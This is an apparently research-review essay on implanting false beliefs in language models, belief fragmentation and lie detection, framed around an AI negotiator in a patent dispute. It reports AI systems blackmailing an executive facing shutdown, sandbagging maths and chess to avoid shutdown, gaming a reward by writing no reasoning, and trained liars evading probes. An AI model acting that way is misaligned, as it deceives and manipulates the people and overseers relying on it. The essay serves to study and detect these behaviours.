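Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied how long it reasoned, up to 1,200 tokens. None of their ways of extending the reasoning consistently reduced belief. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible facts it tended to switch towards the falsehood. However, 1,200 tokens is about 900 words, and an agent preparing for a trial might think for much longer. The researchers also suggest that models may not have learned to use their reasoning to question what they firmly believe, which later training could change.

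Another test comes closer to the claimant's position because it used scenarios where giving the false answer would cause real harm. The researchers compared document-trained models with a model instructed to pretend the fact was true. For the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often. To turn down 40 on the eve of a trial, the claimant's agent needs to hold its belief as steadily as the document-trained models did. The comparison is imperfect, since the pretending model was following an instruction and had nothing to gain from pretending.

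Evidence weakened implanted beliefs much more than argument did. The beliefs fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. An unaltered model shown equally detailed support for the falsehood moved about as far in the other direction, so the effect seems to reflect how much models defer to any authoritative text they are shown. Even if the defendant failed to argue the claimant's agent out of the 60% figure, it might therefore succeed by sending the agent the case law, unless the claimant's company controlled what its agent read.

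### What the probes found

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 statements that put real people, companies and other things into the right or wrong category, then applied it to the implanted facts. After document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the real version as false, except for the most egregious facts.

The probe also read prompted models' false beliefs as true, even though those models gave up the beliefs under pressure. A defendant who relied on such a probe and saw that the claimant's agent marked "our chance is 60%" as true would therefore not know whether the agent would hold to it. Running the probe while the agent is under pressure could help. When the researchers did this by telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the readings fell further for prompted models than for document-trained ones.

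They also tried a much harder test on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by training it on documents, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with statements labeled true or false, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. If any single direction in the model's activations separated implanted falsehoods from truths in general, this probe had a good chance of finding it.

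A linear probe identified most of the false facts, including the egregious and subtle ones. But it missed all those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about events before it. It could not distinguish how the model represented these from how it represented real knowledge. A more complex method might still find a difference, though an actual inspector would also not know in advance which facts were false.

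Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the fact, because training also leaves traces unrelated to truth. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and when the researchers analyzed the probe, they found that it relied partly on a signal for things being normal or conventional. It also relied on a signal for hypothetical scenarios, which is harder to interpret. The model might have represented the implanted facts as suppositions, or the documents might just have read like thought experiments.

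The 20 implanted truths addressed this problem, because a probe that only detected synthetic training would misclassify them. When the researchers removed them, the probe flagged more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, which confirms that document training leaves a detectable mark. All the falsehoods about events after the cutoff still passed as true, as did some about earlier events.

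Smith and colleagues add that knowing how a belief got into a model doesn't settle whether the model holds it. Developers have to check an implanted belief with the same methods as any other, and the model could still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues partly address this. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions but poorly when also instructed to scrutinise its reasoning, while models trained on documents did well on both.

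### What makes a falsehood take

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most of the researchers' measures. The model's ratings, from 1 to 10, of each fact's plausibility were less informative.

When Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, models still came to believe all but the egregiously false claims. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all also made no clear difference. Training on a blog post about the technique didn't protect a model against it. Larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones did.

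An instruction to pretend did protect one model against training on false facts. In the training conversations, the model had been told that the facts were false and that it must act as if they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, it no longer professed the falsehoods. They suspect that the training changed how the model played a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. If so, a negotiator trained to claim 60% while knowing that the truth is 40% may only become a more practised bluffer, and might not come to believe the claim even after years of making it.

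### False facts supplied in the prompt

Training a model separately for each false belief is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special markers in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact between the markers before each document, and tested it on new facts. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned where it came from in its answer or reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

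These beliefs were shallower than individually trained ones, and the model abandoned them more readily when a user insisted that reliable sources disagreed. In one set of such conversations, it still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals 47% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also read the models with the Jacobian lens, counting how many of the ten highest-scoring words at each layer meant something like "false" or "wrong". The count averaged 0.534 just after the original model read a false fact, compared with 0.007 after a true one. A model trained on one false fact scored 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for false facts implanted in other models, so it could still detect other falsehoods to some extent. The model trained to believe marked facts scored 0.013 for false ones and 0.010 for true ones. But this training also cut its count for ordinary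 false statements outside the markers from 1.74 to about a third. Some of the drop for marked false facts may therefore reflect a weaker ability to detect falsehood in general, rather than belief in any particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This is close to selecting for agents that look sincere, and it shows how that can go wrong. In one early run, 17% of the rewarded responses didn't show genuine belief. In another, the model learned to write almost no reasoning and got a perfect score. The final version did better on several tests, but they warn that it may have learned to avoid mentioning the markers while believing the facts no more than before.

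False beliefs also had side effects. The researchers asked models whether various things were real, including minerals, rivers and companies that the researchers had made up. On average, the original model gave the invented things a probability of less than 1% of being real. Models each trained on a single false fact gave them 34%, although they still recognised real things and did as well as before on three tests of general ability. So implanting one overconfident estimate in the claimant's agent might make it more gullible about other things, such as a precedent that the defendant had invented.

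### Beliefs about strength, resolve and chances

Few of these results concern what a model believes about itself. Sutradhar and Roger tested such beliefs with a larger Qwen model, in a scenario where an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. When a marked fact told the model that the situation was real and not a test, it blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the fact, which is no clear change. Without the fact, the model had rarely suspected a test. The model also resorted to blackmail in 14 of 60 runs when a ruthless goal was described as a fact about the assistant, 23 of 60 when the same goal was given as an instruction, and 11 of 60 when it was left out. The researchers don't claim that the model believed any of these statements, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a statement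 or is just going along with it.

None of the 24 facts in the main study was about the model's own prospects, so we can only infer where such beliefs fall on the plausibility scale. The claimant's 60% estimate looks most like a claim about an event after the training cutoff, since the training data contain nothing about this lawsuit and basic world knowledge doesn't rule the number out. The useful overestimates in the dispute are also fairly modest, because larger ones send the case to court. The most profitable false beliefs may therefore be among the easiest to implant and the hardest for a probe to detect.

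On the other hand, a negotiator works with evidence about its own case, and text in the model's context weakened implanted beliefs most. A developer might do better to implant a general premise, such as that courts usually side with patent holders in similar disputes, and let the agent work out the 60% figure itself. That premise would be more like the subtle technical falsehoods, which held up well in conversation but which the stricter probe could identify. Every deal would test an agent's beliefs about its own strength, such as its confidence that it out-negotiates its rivals.

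Resolve is a special case because a belief about one's own conduct can make itself true. Suppose a developer trains the claimant's agent to believe that it always refuses offers below 45. If the belief guides the agent's decisions, the agent will refuse those offers, so the belief is true and the defendant faces a real commitment. If the belief doesn't guide its decisions, the belief is false, but a defendant who discovers this can ignore it. Cicero's forecasts of its own cooperation seem not to have guided its decisions.

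In both studies, researchers chose the falsehoods and tried to make models believe them, either by training a model on the falsehood itself or by training it to accept new facts that the prompt marked as true. No rival responded to what the models believed, so no model gained from such a response. The results therefore apply much better to a company that deliberately builds an overconfident negotiator than to training that gradually produces overconfidence because it is rewarded. In the main study, belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all supported the same story, and a record of good settlements contains far less information about the law than those documents did about their story. A false belief could still arise by accident from ordinary training data, since law firms and patent holders publish a great deal of confident text about their chances. If models give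 as little weight to the credibility of their sources as these experiments suggest, some negotiators may absorb that optimism before anyone starts selecting among them.

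## Whether a network can hold accurate and distorted representations at once

An overconfident negotiator would do less damage if it were overconfident only while negotiating. It could believe it had a 60% chance of winning in court when the defendant made an offer, and a 40% chance when its own company asked for advice. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are often divided in roughly this way, which they call fragmentation. Several recent studies bear on whether a neural network's beliefs could be divided like this.

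### Beliefs that depend on the occasion

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis never used all of them at once. He explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

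Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain how people can miss the consequences of what they know. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) builds on his work. It points out that someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" may still struggle to think of an English word ending in "mt". It also describes a man called Jack, who can immediately answer "apartment 23-H" when asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, but can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. We would wrongly predict that Jack can answer both questions if we said he believes Ogden lives there, and that he can answer neither if we said he doesn't.

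Elga and Rayo's solution is an access table, which lists the information a person can use on each kind of occasion. The person then acts sensibly given the information in the relevant row. False information counts too, so the same kind of table can describe a claimant's agent that is overconfident only in negotiations:

| Occasion | Chance of winning that the agent uses | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
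| The defendant makes an offer | 60% | Refuses anything below 45 |
| The company asks how much royalty income to expect from the case | 40% | Forecasts 40, before legal fees |
| The company considers suing over a smaller patent worth 30 | 40% | Advises against it, because 12 is less than the 15 in fees |

The rows have to be fairly broad. Elga and Rayo warn that if a table divides occasions too finely, it becomes a list of dispositions and explains nothing. If a claimant had a separate row for every possible offer, the table would only list its response to each one, and 60% would no longer usefully describe what it believed.

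The table also doesn't describe how the agent's network is built, which Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, argues that storing beliefs in different parts of a brain isn't enough to make them fragmented. The division has to show up in behaviour, with some actions best explained by the person believing something and others by their not believing it. By this standard, an inspector who finds 40% in one part of a network and 60% in another hasn't yet found a fragmented belief.

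Fragmentation may sometimes be useful. In *Seeing and believing*, Andy Egan argues that there are good reasons to be fragmented besides limited processing power. As Elga and Rayo describe his view, fragmentation may be practically indispensable for creatures whose senses are imperfect but sometimes produce beliefs immediately. If such a creature can't avoid forming some false beliefs, it may do better when those beliefs don't affect everything it does. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) lists how to evaluate fragmented beliefs among the questions that still need work.

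### The dilemma

Suppose a fragmented claimant's 40% estimate can influence how it replies to an offer. If the defendant offers 40 on the eve of the trial, the claimant accepts, because on that estimate it can expect only 25 in court. Its demand for 45 was therefore a bluff, since its 60% estimate was never going to make it refuse. An inspector can prove this by finding the 40% estimate and showing that it affects how the claimant answers offers.

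Now suppose the 40% estimate can't influence the reply. The agent really will refuse an offer of 40, and will lose 15 on average by doing so. Fragmentation may even increase the loss, because new evidence has to reach both estimates. If a ruling in a similar case cuts the real chance to 20% and the agent updates only its accurate estimate, it will keep demanding 45 from a defendant that now expects to lose only 35 in court. The case will go to trial, where the claimant can expect just 5.

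A fragmented agent may still do well overall, because its willingness to refuse gets it 45. But dividing its beliefs can't remove the cost of refusing while keeping the benefit. It can only avoid what the false belief would cost in other decisions, such as whether to sue over the smaller patents.

### Keeping the distortion inside the negotiation

A fragmented agent would therefore do best if the distorted estimate completely controlled the negotiation and the accurate one controlled everything else. The idea of an access table allows this, but it may be hard to keep the two estimates separate.

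Some decisions don't clearly belong on either side. Suppose the defendant says, "If you're so sure of yourself, let's bet 100 on the verdict at even odds." An agent that believes it has a 60% chance of winning expects to gain 20 from this bet, but actually loses 20 on average. If the agent accepts, the defendant should stop negotiating and go to court. On average, the trial would cost the defendant 55 and the bet would earn it 20, so it would lose 35 in total, less than the 45 it would have paid to settle. The claimant would end up with 5 on average.

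The agent can avoid this trap by using its 40% estimate for bets, but turning the bet down gives the defendant a reason to suspect that the agent has a second estimate. The defendant still wouldn't know which estimate determines the agent's replies to offers, and the refusal could have an innocent explanation, such as a company ban on side bets or the agent's dislike of risk. The reluctance to bet that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker language models was largely absent in the strongest ones, so a refusal from a strong model would be more informative.

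Something also has to determine which estimate the agent uses on each occasion. If the agent uses 60% only when it knows that its case is weak, then its accurate knowledge is influencing the negotiation. A simple cue, such as the arrival of an offer, would avoid this, but the defendant might get around it by proposing that the two agents write a neutral forecast for a mediator. If that request doesn't trigger the 60% estimate, the claimant's agent will write 40% and will be able to read that number when the next offer arrives.

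Thinking could have the same effect. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga describe an agent whose shifting attention makes new information available to it. In their theory, rationality requires ordinary agents to think often in ways that make their beliefs more unified. An agent that reasons at length before answering an offer might remember the weak precedents it used in its royalty forecast. To stay fragmented, it would need to keep its reasoning from reaching them, or ignore them when it did.

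Fragmentation within a single network therefore matters most if the company can't split the work between two agents, or if training might produce the division without anyone intending it.

### Two values and a switch

Networks can represent two incompatible answers to a question. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied what inside a language model keeps such answers apart. Given sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

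The researchers looked for a small set of directions in the model's activations that they could copy from one run into another to change its answer. When they copied the right part of the activations from a run where the answer was red into one where it was blue, the model answered red. They call this part a value slot. When they identified the slot using questions about what Anna believed, copying it also changed answers about the real colour, with 87% to 95% as much effect in the three main models, so the slot was not specific to beliefs.

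A separate mechanism near the end of the question, which the researchers call a router, selected which value the model reported. They copied the router's activity from a sentence about someone's belief, which involved a different object and colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the object to be, and never gave the colour from the other sentence. A different router selected the real colour, and neither router worked well in place of the other.

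The researchers removed these routers to check that the model used them in its ordinary work. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut those about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random set of directions had almost no effect.

This is roughly the mechanism a fragmented claimant would need, with two values for one question and a switch that selects between them depending on the occasion. In one model, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the value slot that controlled the answers didn't encode this distinction. An inspector who looked only at the slot would miss the distinction, and one who relied on the probe might mistake what it detected for the switch.

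However, Steele and colleagues studied models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters and a small set of sentence patterns. They also studied beliefs that the models attributed to someone else. The models were never wrong about the cup and had no reason to act on Anna's mistake. When a question didn't specify belief or reality, the models usually answered with the real colour. If an agent's own estimates worked the same way, an unusual question from the defendant might tend to bring out the accurate one.

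### Readings that move with the surrounding text

How strongly a model represents a statement as true also depends on context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate this in several small, now old models, including Llama 2. They then varied the text before the statement. In one set of examples, a proposed answer to a school science question followed premises that supported or contradicted it. In others, it followed unrelated sentences, random characters or nothing.

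Relevant premises moved the probe's readings in the right direction. With one type of probe on Llama 2, the average reading was 50% with no premise, 78% after a supporting one and 24% after a contradicting one. But an unrelated premise typically moved the reading about 90% as much as a relevant one did, and random characters moved it just over 100% as much. Training the probe on examples that included premises reduced both figures to between 50% and 60%.

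The researchers also moved the model's representation of a premise along the direction the probe had identified. Making a premise look false lowered the probe's reading for conclusions that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to have made some use of these representations when drawing conclusions.

These results mean that a reading of 60% in the negotiation and 40% in a budget meeting wouldn't by itself show that an agent was fragmented, because the difference could come from the surrounding words. An inspector could check by repeating the readings with irrelevant text of the same length and style. Fragmentation would be more likely if the estimate rose whenever the defendant made an offer but not when someone discussed the weather.

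Some inconsistency is normal. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate how likely 12 models considered various statements, both alone and given other statements. At most 0.21% of the pairs they tested were exactly consistent with the rules of probability they had adopted, but the typical pair needed an adjustment of only about 1.5 percentage points per number for the locations of cities and about 6 for the definitions of words. A gap of 20 points between a claimant's two estimates would therefore stand out, but a gap of 5 might not.

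### Whether capable models act on one belief or two

Smolin and Wilder's experiments come closer to testing for fragmentation. A single number for each case predicted the most capable models' answers well, and they also tried fitting two. A second number should have improved the predictions if a model had one estimate for describing its beliefs and an unrelated one for acting on them, but it made no detectable difference.

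The predictions also held in new situations. The researchers described the same choice in three ways: as a probability above which the AI should act, as a penalty for each kind of mistake, and as a bet. They fitted their model of behaviour to two of these descriptions and used it to predict answers to the third. They also fitted it on two subjects, such as kidney disease and the party game Werewolf, and tested it on another, the results of social science experiments. For the strongest AI models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the description and the subject were new.

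This is evidence against the idea that capable models are badly fragmented by default. But none of these models had any reason to be fragmented. In the Werewolf cases, for example, the model saw the game from the point of view of a player who wasn't the werewolf, and its answers had no effect on anyone. The claimant's agent, however, has something to gain by using a different estimate in front of its opponent. Repeating the experiment on negotiators trained to get good settlements would be more informative, particularly if some of the questions came from the opposing side.

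Smolin and Wilder also tested how beliefs change as a model thinks. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times from the same starting point, without asking for a probability. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. The reasoning also helped predict the model's later decisions, sometimes a lot.

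So two copies of the claimant's agent could read the same files and enter the negotiation with different estimates. Each copy might use its own estimate for everything, so this isn't fragmentation in Lewis's sense. But an inspector who tested one copy could easily be wrong about another, and a reading taken before the agent had thought about an offer could be out of date by the time it replied.

### Holding a divided belief under pressure

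The defendant will try to get the agent to reconcile the two estimates, and the agent's distorted belief has to withstand this. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would defend five propositions that most people treat as beyond doubt, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat. They held a 20-turn conversation with each model that gave no evidence against the proposition. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, or tried to use the model's earlier concessions against it.

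The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, five times on each proposition. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. All the earlier models eventually gave in, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship much better but still gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything. The researchers marked a turn as a failure if the model gave in during any of the five runs, so the results show that models can be talked out of these positions, but not how often.

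Sokol and colleagues read this as evidence that the propositions weren't core beliefs for these models, meaning beliefs a model would protect even if it couldn't answer the argument against them. But they didn't look inside the models, and they acknowledge that a model might have been accommodating the user or pretending. DeepSeek's model may have been playing along with a scene when it said the Earth was flat after a user asked it to be vulnerable. A claimant's agent could likewise concede in conversation that its chance was only 40% and then refuse an offer of 40, so the defendant would have to make the offer to find out whether the agent would accept it.

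Dies and colleagues did look inside. They defined the stability of a belief as the proportion of other statements the model doesn't reject that leave the belief standing:

stability of P = share of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t

Here *t* is the lowest probability at which the probe classified anything as a belief for that model and subject. To estimate the probability of P given x, they wrote sentences of the form "Given x, P" and read the model's internal response. In their example, a model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

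They compared pairs of beliefs that a model held with about the same confidence, and challenged the model on each belief three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was uncertain in most combinations, though, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero in only 11 and entirely below zero in one.

If this measure holds up, it could help an inspector find a distorted belief that doesn't fit with the rest of an agent's knowledge. If an agent believed it would probably win but also correctly believed that courts had rejected three similar claims, its belief about winning should be fairly unstable, and the defendant could exploit that instability. But a low score wouldn't prove that anything was distorted, since true beliefs varied in stability too. And an agent might get a high score if its developer had implanted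 a set of consistent false beliefs about patent law. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong belief would also be very stable if it resisted all counterevidence.

### Whose belief it is

These experiments measure different things that are easy to confuse. The claimant's agent might represent its company's chief executive as believing the chance is 60%, which is like representing Anna's belief about the cup. The agent can use that figure to predict what the chief executive will say, while using 40% for all its own decisions. A defendant that mistook the 60% for the agent's own estimate would pay 45 unnecessarily.

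The agent might instead use 60% while it plays a confident litigator. The false belief then controls what the agent does only while the role lasts. If the role covers the whole negotiation and nobody can interrupt it, the defendant has to take the belief as seriously as any other. If the company can say "stop pretending and tell us whether to accept", the agent may go back to 40%, so the defendant should wait for that.

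The agent might instead believe the 60% figure outright and use it in and out of character, with the defendant and with its own company, until evidence changed its mind. Developers try to create this kind of belief when they implant a false fact, and it is the most damaging kind to hold. The fragmented claimant is most like the agent playing a role, but nobody has told it to play one, so there may be no instruction it could drop.

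This raises the question of who or what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, meaning the trained weights, from an instance, meaning those weights plus the text of one conversation. They also mention that beliefs might belong to a persona, but they didn't test this. Their results suggest that models and instances are both useful units for predicting behaviour. Evidence from one instance usually helped predict the behaviour of another instance with the same weights, but evidence from the same instance was generally better.

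The same method could be extended to personas. Researchers could run many conversations in which the negotiator reasons about the case, giving it the role of a confident litigator in half of them. If its estimates clustered around 60% with the role and 40% without it, it would make sense to attribute the false belief to the persona. If the estimates varied as much within each group as between the two groups, the belief would belong to the instance.

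Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat beliefs as traits of a character that a model displays in its behaviour, and measure how consistently it displays them. They found that traits such as truthfulness could stay constant through a conversation in some contexts, but in others would come to mirror what the model had already said. A negotiator might therefore become more confident in a belief simply because its earlier messages were confident. A fresh copy without those messages might not share the belief.

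What an overseer should fix depends on where the belief comes from. If the 60% estimate comes from the weights, the developer has to retrain the model. If it comes from a persona, changing the instructions may be enough, and if it comes from one conversation, the company can start a new one. The defendant only needs to know what the instance it is negotiating with will do.

### Which estimate will decide

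Suppose the defendant's inspection finds estimates of both 40% and 60% in the claimant's agent. If the defendant offers 26, it will pay 26 if the lower estimate determines the agent's reply, but 55 on average if the higher one does. So it should offer 45 only if it thinks there is at least a 66% chance that the higher estimate will determine the reply. A fragmented agent can lose the benefit of its false belief just because an inspector has also found the true one and can't tell which will determine the reply.

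Ward and colleagues use a test of intention that seems promising here. They tell a model that some outcome will happen whatever it does, and see whether it changes its response. If the claimant's agent stopped claiming 60% after learning that the defendant had irrevocably agreed to pay 45, that would suggest it had made the claim to get the money. But a fragmented agent might do the same, because the news would end the negotiation and the agent would switch to the estimate it uses for everything else. The test would detect bluffing, but it could also mistake a divided belief for a bluff.

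Changing each estimate separately while the agent is considering an offer would be more informative. If lowering the 60% estimate makes the agent accept 26, and changing the 40% estimate has no effect, then the agent is acting on the distorted belief. The inspector could also disable whatever selects between the two estimates and see which one the agent then uses. Steele and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is possible in principle, at least for small models and simple sentences. It requires much more access than reading activations does, so an overseer could probably do it long before a rival could.

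The inspector would also have to test the agent in the right circumstances. An agent might use an estimate of 60% when it rejects an early offer of 30, because it can still hope for a better one, and an estimate of 40% when it faces a last offer of 40 just before trial. The agent has the most reason to use the accurate estimate when it answers that last offer, so the inspector needs to know which estimate it will use then.

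## Whether present instruments can tell a lie from a sincere error

The argument that inspection rewards sincere false beliefs depends on an instrument that flags an AI negotiator for saying 60% while internally representing 40%, but clears one that believes 60%. Developers of lie detectors usually report how often their instrument is right, which they can measure only with statements they already know to be lies or honest. With language models, it is hard to be sure which statements are which.

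### Why the test is circular

Suppose researchers train two negotiators that both say 60%, and want to check that a detector flags only the one that is bluffing. They first have to determine which one is bluffing, and any way of doing so is itself a kind of lie detection. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute point out that researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. If no method exposes an agent's bluff, researchers will leave the agent out of the test or label it honest, so a high score doesn't show that the detector would catch such an agent.

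*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The text given to the model may clearly establish the fact, as when a case file puts the claimant's chance at 40%. The model may give one answer under pressure and another when researchers remove it. Or researchers may have trained the model on a task it could do well only by absorbing the fact. None of these is conclusive, because a model can ignore a file, its belief can change between two conversations, and it can learn a task as a habit without absorbing the fact.

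The third kind of evidence usually involves model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a trait such as concealment. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved deceptively. One of these three did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and its creators wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

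Another family of models gave hints about a secret word that never appeared in their training data. They might have learned which hints to give without representing the word, so the hints don't prove that they knew it. The best evidence of knowledge came from models trained to assume that the user was a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing this when asked. But one model trained to assume its users were women treated them as men 23% of the time in new tests, so it's unclear whether such a model is lying when it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

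Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which also gives unreliable answers about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked the unaltered model 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, it falsely confessed on four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. Researchers who used its confessions to label when it was lying would get some labels wrong.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

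Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some made up academic citations, some praised the work of anyone who seemed to be an Anthropic researcher, and some deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions asked in English. All of them denied their behaviour when asked directly. To make each one, the researchers described the behaviour in a model's instructions and collected its answers to about 2,000 questions. Another model tidied up the answers, and the researchers trained the organism on them with the instructions removed.

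These models reasoned in writing before they answered, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One model wrote that it knew its user was female and should deny it, then said it had no information about the user's gender. But the researchers had also trained the models on reasoning text, so the reasoning might have been just another trained habit. To check, they tested whether some of the models used their beliefs in unfamiliar tasks. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the model that believed its user was female chose the feminine form of "went". Models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks when built on the older Qwen model and 78% when built on the newer one. On 94% of unfamiliar questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

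The researchers tried four detectors. The first was a judge, a separate language model that read the whole conversation, including the reasoning. The second was a probe that read the model's activations as it made its statement. The third, called Did-You-Lie, was a probe that read the activations as the model answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The fourth asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern that would indicate lying in the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". For comparison, the researchers also tested the detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, whose instructions had led them to lie about trivia they knew.

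They report two measures. Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest statements equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest statements cleared) / 2

A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The other measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold above which the detector flags a statement as a lie.

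| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept the conversations whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. On prompted lies, it scored 0.98 for some of the most capable reasoning models but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without writing out its reasoning first.

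The first probe scored trained lies above honest statements about 75% of the time, yet it was hardly better than chance at sorting lies from honest statements. The likely reason is that the researchers had set its cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and that cut-off was wrong for these models. An inspector could do better with a different cut-off, but would need some known lies from the same model to find it.

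The statement probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance when the researchers merely instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. These two detectors seem to have trouble with this kind of secret, whether a model is trained or told to keep it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so training probably explains its drop.

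### What a reading is worth

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has some goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

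The weak hope could be enough for the claimant's developer, since it can use flags to choose which conversations to look into. The defendant needs more, because it has to decide whether to offer 26 or 45. Suppose half of the agents that claim 60% are bluffing. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might flag 31% of bluffs and 1% of sincere claims. About 59% of the agents it cleared would then be sincere. That is below the 66% needed to justify offering 45, so the defendant should offer everyone 26, and a sincere false belief would earn no more than a bluff.

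If the balanced accuracy were 0.85, with the detector flagging 71% of bluffs and still only 1% of sincere claims, about 77% of the cleared agents would be sincere, and it would make sense to pay them 45. On these assumptions, detector accuracy differs enough between prompted and trained lies to change whether the false belief is profitable.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bluffs a detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly passes, so a score of 0.65 can't be compared directly with the 53% catch rate that made sincerity advantageous in the quantity game. The detector above catches 31% of bluffs, and another with the same score might catch 60% but wrongly flag 30% of honest statements.

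### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

A detector might do better if it learned from lies that models told of their own accord rather than from statements researchers wrote for them. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They typically asked a question neutrally, asked it again in a situation that encouraged a false answer, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. In one setting, they told a chess-playing model that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high, and it chose a worse move. They then trained models in Google's Gemma 3 family to report whether they had lied.

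Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies it included. On other kinds, the AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without that training. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability did well on another, but those trained on factual lies did not detect lies told in a role. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't help.

Simply asking worked much better with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may tend to stay in character. Some of their settings were easy, though. The instructions openly told the model to lie, so anyone who read the whole transcript could tell that it was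 lying.

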